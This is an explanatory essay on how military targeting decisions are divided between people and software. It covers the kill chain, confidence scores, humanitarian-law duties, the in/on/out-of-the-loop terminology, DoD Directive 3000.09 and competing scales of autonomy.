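# Levels of machine autonomy in military decisions, and using limits on uncertainty to set them

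## How a military decision is divided between people and machines

Machine autonomy in military decisions is the extent to which software, rather than a person, carries out the steps that lead to the use of force. Those steps include spotting an object, identifying it, choosing a weapon and giving the order to fire. Machines have long done some of this work. A landmine, for example, explodes without an operator. Machine learning software, which learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, is now increasingly used to find and choose targets.

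Armed forces usually describe autonomy by the role a person plays. The person is in the loop if the machine waits for approval of each action, on the loop if the person can only stop the machine, and out of the loop if the person can do neither. Some authors propose using a numerical limit on uncertainty to choose among these levels. The machine may act alone only when its uncertainty is below the limit, and it passes every other case to a person.

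In a May 2024 UK government concept note, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle place decisions on a scale that runs from people deciding alone to machines deciding alone. In the middle, people supply the context, goals and constraints, while machines process data, find patterns and recommend. The note also repeats a familiar list of strengths, in which people are better at improvising and judging, and machines are better at speed, routine and deduction. That list comes from a 2002 article and is much older than the software armies now apply it to, so it is a poor guide to what a machine can do today. Examining the work one step at a time is more useful.

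### The targeting cycle

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, issued in 2021, distinguishes two ways of preparing an attack. In deliberate targeting, staff plan days ahead for an order that normally covers 24 hours of flying. Dynamic targeting deals with whatever that order left out and may have to finish within minutes. Its six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain, are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

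Suppose that a mobile rocket launcher, which nobody had planned for, drives out of a wood.

In the **find** step, a sensor picks up something that might be a target. Commanders have already set the priorities and the areas to watch, and software can do the watching. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff from the U.S. Army War College, describes a program that continuously scans sensor feeds and alerts an analyst when it detects a new target.

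**Fix.** Staff turn more sensors on the object to confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to attack. Software can merge the sensor data. A person may have to decide whether the launcher is worth diverting a drone from other work. Staff also estimate how long the launcher will stay exposed.

**Track.** Sensors follow the launcher. If they lose it, the process returns to fixing its position and sometimes to finding it. Software suits this step well, though a person may again have to decide between competing demands for scarce sensors.

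**Target.** This is often the longest step. Staff check the launcher against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the directives on when and how forces may fight) and the list of places they must not strike. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. Lowrance and colleagues divide the step into parts. They would let software pick the best available weapon, since that is an optimisation problem, and check whether the shot endangers friendly aircraft, troops or civilians. They reserve the last part, validation and authorisation, for a person.

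**Engage.** Someone confirms that the launcher is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it.

**Assess.** Sensors look at the result, and staff decide whether to recommend another strike. Software can help to estimate the damage.

The steps follow a looser order in practice than in the list. An armed drone that detects the launcher may find and fix it almost at once, and its crew may then go through the target and engage steps without a long approval process. Several people also usually share the human role. According to the U.S. Air Force, a commander can delegate the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information about the situation, but for some sensitive targets, someone above the commander of the whole joint force holds that authority.

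Speed is the main reason for giving more of these steps to software. Lowrance and colleagues expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day. If an analyst has to recheck every detection, a queue forms, and the launcher can fire or drive away while its detection waits. They propose letting some detections skip the queue, but leave testing the design to future work. Even when an officer must authorise an attack, software may already have chosen which objects the officer sees, in what order, and with which weapon assigned to each.

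### Weapons and decision-support systems

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a stored "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Mines fit the definition, as do some loitering munitions (armed drones that circle until they detect a target) and some close-range guns that shoot down incoming missiles. None of these needs AI. A missile that steers itself to a target a person has picked falls outside the definition.

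A decision-support system finds, ranks, predicts or recommends, but it does not release weapons, and a person decides whether to act on its output. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare these systems with autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An autonomous weapon works only at the point of attack, where it applies a general decision that people made earlier ("vehicles of this type, in this area, for the next two hours") to whatever it encounters. A decision-support system can shape almost the whole targeting cycle, from drawing up target lists to judging the damage, but its user makes each particular decision to attack.

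Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems require different judgments from the people who use them. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, and the ICRC concludes that this person must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike beforehand. The user of a decision-support system sees a particular target on the screen and must judge whether to believe what the screen shows. Arguments about one kind of system may therefore not apply to the other. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) makes this point about military debates generally and urges researchers and policymakers to name the exact system they mean.

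Some systems can fall into more than one category. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In its manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. Both modes use the same missiles and radar, and only the permission to fire changes. The Patriot is therefore a good model for any proposal to use a number to determine who acts, because such a proposal amounts to switching automatically between the two modes, case by case.

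### Labels, scores and errors

The number usually comes from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. For images it is typically a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable settings. Engineers show the network many pictures that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the settings until the network's answers match the labels. Given a new picture, the network turns the pixels into one raw number for each category. A last calculation, called softmax, converts those raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

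score for category *i* = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here *z* is a raw number and *n* is the number of categories. If a network has three categories, and a picture of our launcher produces raw numbers of 4 for "rocket launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "tank", the scores are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The program reports "rocket launcher, 0.94", where 0.94 is its confidence score.

Lowrance and colleagues interpret such a score as the probability that the target is there. The accuracy of that interpretation depends on calibration, which is how closely the scores match how often the outputs are right, and the formula does not guarantee it. The scores must also add up to 1 across the categories the designers chose. If this network is shown a fire engine, its scores for launcher, lorry and tank will still add up to 1, unless the designers added a category for everything else.

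A classifier can produce a false positive, such as labelling a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher, or a false negative, such as missing a launcher that is in the picture. Blanchard and Bruun point out that in an autonomous weapon, a false positive leads directly to an attack unless something stops it. In a decision-support system, it does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. But people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, so human review does not guarantee that the error will be caught.

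False negatives are harder to catch because they produce no alert to review. Lowrance and colleagues see only one remedy, which is for analysts to spot-check the raw imagery without prompts from the software. A rule that sends doubtful alerts to a person therefore doesn't help when the software misses a launcher and raises no alert.

Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off, the score at which the program treats a detection as real. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 means that the program mistakes fewer lorries for launchers but drops more real launchers. If the program sends low-scoring detections to an analyst instead of dropping them, a higher cut-off gives the analyst more to review. Which error is worse depends on what the program is looking for. A false positive can lead to a farmer's death when the program is looking for launchers, as can a false negative when it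 is looking for civilians near a launcher.

### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, sets three duties that every attack must meet, whatever software is involved.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians (unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects.
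- **Proportionality:** attackers may not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, to keep incidental harm to a minimum and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

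A confidence score is relevant only to the first duty, and only to part of it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective while it carries them but generally not afterwards. A classifier can correctly label that vehicle "lorry" with a score of 0.99 without establishing whether it is a military objective at that moment. The ICRC argues more broadly that the definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" require judgement about context and values that no formula can entirely replace. Proportionality is even further from what a classifier measures, because it requires weighing expected deaths against a military gain that depends on the rest of the battle. How sure an attacker must be on any of these points is a separate dispute.

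### Ninety seconds and a score of 0.94

*The Standard We Have Yet Chosen*, a 2026 article by Major Matthew Jefferies, brings these pieces together in an illustrative scenario. The article appeared on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. Jefferies addresses the scenario to the reader as "you" and does not tie it to a named operation.

At 0247, an Australian commander in a coalition headquarters receives a recommendation from a model supplied by an allied country, with a confidence score of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list for dynamic targeting. An allied intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits, but the commander has never met any of its members. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the Australian legal officer on the radio has thirty seconds to give advice. The commander asks whether they are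 working to the ally's standard or their own, puts one improvised question to the allied cell, and authorises the strike. It goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for six months because no published Australian doctrine had settled how the three legal duties apply to this kind of recommendation.

Jefferies took the ninety-second figure from his earlier article in The Cove, *The 90-Second War*, where it rests on a projection by defence analysts. He adds in an endnote that neither the Pentagon nor the U.S. command for the Middle East has validated it. According to the same article, people had under 48 seconds to review each target in the opening hours of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026. That figure matches about 900 strikes in twelve hours, but it is the average gap between strikes. It would equal the review time only if one person had checked every target, one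 after another, with none of the checking done beforehand. Neither figure is a measurement, although American doctrine confirms that deadlines in dynamic targeting are short.

The scenario also does not specify what the 0.94 confidence score refers to. It might be the model's confidence that this is the person or object on the list, that the observed habits resemble those of known fighters, or that the target is where the model places it. None of these amounts to confidence that the strike is lawful. Even at face value, a score of 0.94 means that about six in every hundred such recommendations are wrong. If all seven targets on the list had that score and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 35 per cent.

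In Jefferies's account, the model's score of 0.94 does not affect who is in charge. The model is a decision-support system, so the commander would also have had to decide at 0.60 or 0.99. A limit fixed in advance could make the score affect who decides. If the limit were 0.90, the system might have gone ahead while the commander watched, but a limit of 0.95 would have required it to stop and refer the decision to the commander.

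## Human in, on and out of the loop

The three levels differ in what the machine does if the person says nothing, and in whether the person can stop it. With a human in the loop, the machine does not act until the person tells it to. With a human on the loop, it acts unless the person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and the person cannot stop it.

Suppose an armed drone has found the rocket launcher that drove out of the wood, and its operator is busy with another screen. If the operator is in the loop, the drone circles until someone answers its request to attack or its fuel runs low. If the operator is on the loop, the drone attacks, though the operator could have called it off by looking up in time. If the operator is out of the loop, the drone attacks and the operator could not have stopped it.

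In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, a paper from the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory, Hobbs and Li (2023) define the levels in the same way and explain when each makes sense. Approval in advance suits slow, separate decisions, such as planning a trajectory, while supervision suits work that moves too fast for a person to approve each step. They see a case for leaving the person out of the loop where regular communication is impossible.

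Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop can depend on which action is being considered. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver who switches the system on and steers is in the loop for the task of driving the car, but is on the loop for the task of keeping a safe distance, which the driver only watches. *Principles into Practice*, a British publication on military AI ethics, similarly complains that many people who talk about the loop never define which loop they mean. For weapons, the most useful action to consider is the attack on a particular target, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to each attack.

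### From fire control to killer robots

The term "loop" comes from engineering. In a control loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with the desired value, a motor makes a correction, and the sensor measures again. An anti-aircraft gun that follows an aeroplane works this way. If a gunner turns the handle in response to what the sight shows, the gunner is literally part of the loop.

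In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced "human in the loop" to research on missile fire control in the 1950s. The earliest clear use they found in print is in a 1958 report from the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, though they suspect that engineers were already saying it in the 1940s. For these engineers, the person in the loop was there to operate the controls, and watching the machine for safety was a separate role. Two of the most widely cited, Birmingham and Taylor, observed in 1954 that people adapt to whatever controls they have, which compensates for bad designs but makes people hard to describe with equations. They wanted the person's task to be as simple as possible, ideally no more complex than an amplifier's.

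In 1963, Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme, listed "man out of the loop" among the catchphrases of the day. "On the loop" is much more recent. Anderson and Fort's earliest example is a 2000 paper on devices that let people feel virtual museum objects, where the phrase has nothing to do with supervision. By 2011, researchers were using it for people who monitor software as it plans drone missions.

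Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) gives a more pointed history, in which engineers required a person in the loop who could halt the system, and policymakers later adopted "on the loop" to move people further away. The claim about engineers fits poorly with Anderson and Fort's finding that early engineers mostly wanted the person to be a well-behaved component. The claim about policymakers has better evidence. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told a Senate committee that the armed forces had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to decide fast enough. DiNapoli quotes the exchange, in which the general also mentioned systems where "the human is the loop".

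The three terms, borrowed from circuit design, entered the campaign against autonomous weapons with *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It sorted robotic weapons into those that use force only on a human command (human in the loop), those that a human operator can override (human on the loop), and those that need no human input (human out of the loop). Human Rights Watch also counts a supervised weapon as "fully autonomous" if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. The report called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons.

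### The Pentagon's categories

Two days after that report came out, the U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which uses its own terms. The definitions here come from the 2023 edition, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed to let operators stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator still chooses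 the targets.

| Loop term | If the person says nothing | If the person says stop | Closest term in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No attack | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Attack | No attack | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Attack | Attack | Autonomous (with no separate name for the unsupervised kind) |

The match is loose, partly because the directive's "autonomous" covers both of the lower rows. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pointed this out, but "autonomous" and "out of the loop" are still easy to confuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates the directive's autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised ones, although the directive treats supervised weapons as a subset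 of autonomous ones. Two people who agree on all the facts about a country's ship guns can therefore still disagree about whether it has autonomous weapons.

Whether a weapon is "semi-autonomous" under the directive depends on who selected the target, whereas the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" depend on who has to act before the attack. Some missiles switch on their seeker, the sensor in the nose, only after launch. The directive counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator chose. If the operator chose a particular flotilla, the crew approved the launch, but nobody approved the hit on the specific vessel the seeker found, and there may be no way to stop the missile by then.

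Much depends here on how broadly "specific target group" is read. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an essay responding to the June memorandum, describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The case is clearer under the silence test, because no one has to say anything before a drone hits a tank. For each of those tanks, people are on the loop if they can still recall the drones and out of it if they can't.

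The directive also excludes mines and any software that is not a weapon system, including most decision-support systems.

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its definitions allow for weapons that attack without approval. Officials nevertheless often describe the policy as keeping a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, quotes a defence official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) reports that officials have given the same reassurance at many panels and conferences, and argues that a human in the loop has never been the Pentagon's policy. Human Rights Watch made a similar mistake in its 2013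 review, which said the directive had a basic requirement for a human "in the loop" in decisions to use lethal force.

### Hard cases

Air-defence weapons give their operators different roles, though they look like the standard example of a human on the loop. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx, which first went to sea in 1980, can search for an incoming missile, track it, fire and check the result by itself. In that mode it fires without waiting for a command, so an operator who can stop it is on the loop. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, needed an operator's command to fire when Human Rights Watch described it in 2012. The operator received a recommendation from the system and had to give the command almost at once or lose the chance to intercept, but was still in the loop. Germany's Mantis had an operator who, according to its description, "only has to monitor". Human Rights Watch could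 not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. If it did not, the human was out of the loop, even with an operator at the console.

In 2005 the United States sent the C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx, to Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. A U.S. Army publication described an operator who certifies each target, which sounds like a human in the loop. The robotics writer Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, described an operator with only a veto and about half a second to use it. That is enough time to react, but hardly enough to work out whether a radar track is a mortar round or a friendly helicopter. If Singer is right, it makes sense to treat the human as out of the loop for that shot, because the veto would come too late to stop it.

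Human Rights Watch's rule about limited supervision supports the same conclusion. Yet in 2013 the organization excluded the Phalanx, the C-RAM and Iron Dome from its proposed ban, on the grounds that they follow pre-programmed steps in a structured setting and fire at munitions. That seems reasonable, but it means that its argument depended on the nature of the target and the setting as well as on the human's place in the loop.

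Loitering munitions can fall under any of the three labels. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it. After launch it attacks without further human approval, so the human is out of the loop unless someone can call it back. A crew that launches it against any radar in an area has chosen a type of target but not a particular radar, so the weapon also counts as autonomous under the directive. If the same aircraft had a video link and an abort button, its operator would be on the loop, and if it needed the operator's approval before diving, the operator would be in the loop.

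Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that hunted convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the strikes. Accounts of Russia's V2U drone also conflict. Just Security, relying on Ukrainian intelligence, reports that the V2U can choose and attack targets with no operator involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

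In 2010, South Korea installed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun, for testing along its border with the North. The gun detects people by heat and movement and alerts a command post, where soldiers can speak to the intruder and decide whether to fire. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) therefore describes the targeting as autonomous but not the trigger, which means a human is in the loop. However, the journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers reported an automatic mode in which the robot makes the decision, while a spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. Both accounts could be accurate if the design included the mode but the army never had it. As with the Patriot, whether a human is in the loop depends on the mode of operation and can't be determined from the product's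 name alone.

In the last case, which involves no autonomous weapon, software produces a list of targets and an officer approves them one by one. No attack happens without that approval, so the officer is in the loop, as was the commander in Jefferies's scenario. This classification is correct but not very informative, because it doesn't show whether the officer understood the evidence or what the software left off the list. An American delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons acknowledged the problem in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote: an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. CSIS proposes to treat software of this kind as a weapon system once it can select targets and direct an attack without further human intervention. Under that proposal, software that still needs an officer's approval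 is not a weapon system, however brief the approval is.

If the procedure changed so that the list went to the aircrews at a fixed time unless the officer struck off a name, the same officer with the same screen would be on the loop.

### The labels change places

Dresp-Langley (2021), in *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines*, reverses the usual order of these terms. The paper sets out three levels of AI, which Dresp-Langley attributes to a 2017 report on autonomous weapons. At the first, "human on the loop", a person starts and controls every step. At the second, "human in the loop", the person controls only some of the steps. A reader who took a promise of "human on the loop" in this sense would expect far more human control than an operator with a stop button provides.

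Subtler differences in meaning are more common. Anderson and Fort list ten meanings of "human in the loop" alone, from a trainee in a simulation to a person who trains an algorithm. In 2019, a European Commission expert group defined the term as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. A person can have that capability even if the machine never has to wait for them, so the definition would include many systems that weapons specialists call "on the loop".

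People can disagree about which label applies even when they have the same arrangement in mind. The U.S. Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter, and in 2022 its secretary, Frank Kendall, compared the pilot to someone "calling plays" for a team. DiNapoli notes that it is tempting to describe such a pilot as on the loop, but that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, describes a human who gives only the initial order as "out of the loop". To settle this with the silence test, we would need to know whether the pilot can call off the drone after giving the order.

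### Whether to keep the words

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the term "loop" altogether, arguing in *Humanwashing* that most deployed decision systems don't have one. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to the controller, the controller sends instructions to the motors, and the sensors then detect what the motors did. A system that recommends a decision takes in data from many places and produces a result that does not routinely return to those places, so a person who reads the result is at the end of a line. Wilson and colleagues think "in the loop" also blurs two kinds of involvement, since a colleague who "keeps you in the loop" sends you information and normally expects you to do nothing. They use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system sound good and leaves out its possible drawbacks.

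Their examples are mainly civilian, and their argument applies unevenly to military systems. It applies much better to a target list than to a homing missile or the Phalanx, which both contain a control loop. Staff do assess the damage after a strike, which closes a loop of sorts, but people run that loop slowly, and it comes too late to correct the strike.

DiNapoli, a U.S. Army lawyer, objects to the phrase on different grounds: it sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement, and it draws attention to the last person in the chain and away from those who chose the target types or tested the software. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt "meaningful human control" instead, as a standard for the whole process. Just Security describes that term as equally ambiguous, so the switch would replace a narrow question that has a fairly clear answer with a broader one that still needs defining.

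Just Security is concerned that the level may exist only on paper. Its example is the Altius, a family of drones made by the American company Anduril. According to the essay, the drone can carry out an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when the drone identifies a possible target, the operator makes the final call, which means a human is in the loop. Going by these accounts, the Altius could be an autonomous weapon, but the way its users operate it makes it semi-autonomous. The directive's definition permits this because it depends on what a weapon is "intended" to do. An order could therefore move the drone between categories without any hardware change that an inspector or an enemy would notice.

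The argument for keeping the labels is that they mark a real difference in who must act. Wilson and colleagues accept a version of this, since they include whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction first among the things a designer has to settle. They object to treating that as the only dimension. Some researchers prefer finer scales, with up to ten levels or several dimensions, for the same reason.

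A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop must step in to stop one. This difference matters most when the person fails to act, which can happen for many reasons in war. According to CSIS, most present-day drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the operator. That is a serious weakness for the army that owns them, but a weapon that needs approval for each attack will not attack while it is cut off. A weapon with a human on the loop carries on after the link fails, and the human is then out of the loop. The difference also matters when a weapon wrongly identifies a target. With a human in the loop, someone has to agree with the error before it can kill anyone, whereas with a human on the loop, the error can kill if nobody objects in time.

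A change in doctrine can remove that protection, as the Altius shows, and so can a bored operator who approves everything. The difference is still real, but a label is only as reliable as the procedure behind it. A numerical limit would make that procedure harder to follow, because an operator's silence would have different effects for different targets. With the limit at 0.95, silence would stop an attack on a target that scored 0.94 and permit one on a target that scored 0.96. An operator who lost track of which rule applied could believe they were withholding approval while the system was already attacking.

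## Finer scales of autonomy and the case against levels

The three loop levels depend only on who must act before an attack. They leave out how much of the earlier work the software did and how much the person knows about that work. Researchers have proposed finer scales since the 1970s, and the best known came from work on underwater robots.

### Ten levels for an undersea robot

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways for people to control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed from a distance. They did not think that anyone could yet build a fully autonomous machine for this work, so they examined how a person and a computer might share it. They described the options as ten levels, which Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, summarise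 roughly as follows:

1. The operator does everything.
2. The computer offers several possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the choice to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out that action if the operator approves.
6. The computer gives the operator a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, then informs the operator.
8. The computer acts and informs the operator only on request.
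9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the operator.
10. The computer does everything and ignores the operator.

If the action is an attack, the human is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop at levels 7 to 10. The commander in Jefferies's scenario was at level 4 if people then carried out the strike, or at level 5 if the authorisation went straight to a weapon. The C-RAM gun whose operator had about half a second to veto a shot belongs at level 6, but so would a gun that allowed ten minutes. Even a ten-level scale doesn't account for the time allowed, which determines whether a veto is any use.

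The scale also combines several variables. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the operator sees, levels 4 to 7 in who acts, and levels 7 to 9 in what the operator finds out afterwards. A machine that displayed every option and then fired without waiting for an answer would have no obvious place on it.

### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. They wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

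Jefferies's scenario, with its score of 0.94, looks like this when divided into the four functions:

| Function | Who did it | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors, and an allied intelligence cell that studied the target for sixteen hours | Mixed |
| Analysing information | The model, which produced the recommendation and the score | High |
| Choosing an action | The model recommended a strike and the commander authorised it | Fairly low |
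| Carrying out the action | The forces that made the strike, without the model | Low |

"In the loop" describes only the last two rows, not the analysis in the second row. The Phalanx in its automatic mode would be high in all four rows. Switching the Patriot from manual to auto-fire raises the level in only the last two.

The table also shows that the 0.94 is a measurement of the analysis. A rule that let the system attack above 0.95 would use that measurement to set the level of automation for choosing and carrying out the attack. Someone would have to justify that step separately, because a correct identification doesn't make an attack lawful or wise.

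### Three meanings of "more autonomous"

In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2015) thinks that people use the word "autonomy" for three different things: the task the machine performs, its relationship to the person in charge (in, on or out of the loop) and the machine's sophistication. A toaster and a landmine are both simple mechanical devices that work without a person once someone has activated them. They differ only in the task, which is what makes the landmine a weapon.

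Scharre calls the three dimensions independent. For example, the decades-old Harpy attacks radars without anyone's approval, while a modern model that ranks targets from months of surveillance can be far more sophisticated yet unable to attack anything. Better software gives people a reason to take a person out of the loop, but somebody still has to change the procedure.

Calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless until the speaker names the task. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, list the tasks within a single attack, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking them, selecting one, aiming, timing the shot, homing in and detonating. A guided missile may do the last two alone after a person has selected the target. A policy document from a group of NATO countries similarly recommended speaking of "autonomous functions"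 instead of autonomous vehicles. Scharre also rejects the question of when machines will reach "full autonomy", arguing that no machine will perform every military task and that people will still choose machines' missions.

### A military scale from 2026

Scales for whole systems have nevertheless kept appearing. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the U.S. National Defense University, sets out five levels and describes what happens to human judgment at each.

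| Level | What the system does | The person's role | What happens to judgment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | The person gains help and keeps control of the analysis | Too much confidence in the data |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes plans | Holds the main authority but relies on the software | The software's framing affects perception before deliberation starts | Fewer options considered, early bias |
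| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set limits | Oversees and can intervene | The person hands over mental work and engages less deeply | Passive monitoring |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts alone within defined missions | Exercises authority earlier, in design and authorisation | Apparent reliability leads people to defer | Nobody clearly responsible |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action | Judgment no longer takes place at the point of action | Unclear attribution, escalation, confused command |

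Annett and Giordano argue that people still exercise judgment as autonomy rises, but at a different stage. At the lower levels a person judges a particular action, while at the higher levels designers and policymakers make judgments in advance, so deliberation at the moment of the attack is lost. Annett and Giordano also hold that risk grows when people engage less, not because of autonomy alone. They therefore recommend questioning the model's assumptions at level 2, compulsory review points at level 3, and testing before deployment and limits in doctrine at level 5.

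The commander in Jefferies's scenario fits level 2, where the table warns about framing. The essay doesn't measure these effects, so the table is better read as plausible hypotheses than as findings. The essay also defines meaningful human involvement broadly. A person can satisfy the definition by being able to challenge or override the system at the point of decision, or through "upstream design authority", which could mean that an engineer's choices a year before the attack are enough.

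The scale also combines the dimensions that Scharre separates. At each higher level, the machine is more sophisticated and the person is further from the action. A landmine doesn't fit that progression, because it is very crude and yet no operator is present when it explodes. Annett and Giordano would let commanders adjust the level to the mission and its risks, and would require human approval once a situation escalates past a defined threshold, but they don't propose a number for that threshold.

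### The case against levels

Fourteen years earlier, the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, had advised against such scales in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and concluded that they did more harm than good in designing systems.

Its main complaint was that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. An engineer with orders to reach the next level adds functions to the machine. The result may work well in the conditions the engineer expected and fail in others, and the army then needs extra staff to fill the gaps. Levels also suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a drone can follow its route by itself while one person points the camera and another approves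 each shot, so it is at several levels at once. The Defense Science Board recommended that designers look at a system in three ways instead:

- **By user:** which tasks the computer takes from the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander.
- **By time:** how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of a mission.
- **By trade-off:** what the design gives up, such as the ability to cope with surprises in return for the best performance in familiar conditions.

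The task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, and it worried that talk of levels added to fears of uncontrollable machines. It was writing about the design and purchase of unmanned vehicles, including functions such as automatic landing, so its advice is less decisive for a lawyer who needs to know whether anyone approved an attack. Four months later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which does sort weapons into categories. Those categories concern particular functions, selecting and engaging targets, so they avoid much of the criticism of levels.

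*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) took the criticism further by distinguishing a machine's self-sufficiency, its ability to manage without help, from its self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's controllers let the early Mars rovers do less than they were capable of, because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A single scale hides both errors, because each is a mismatch between self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

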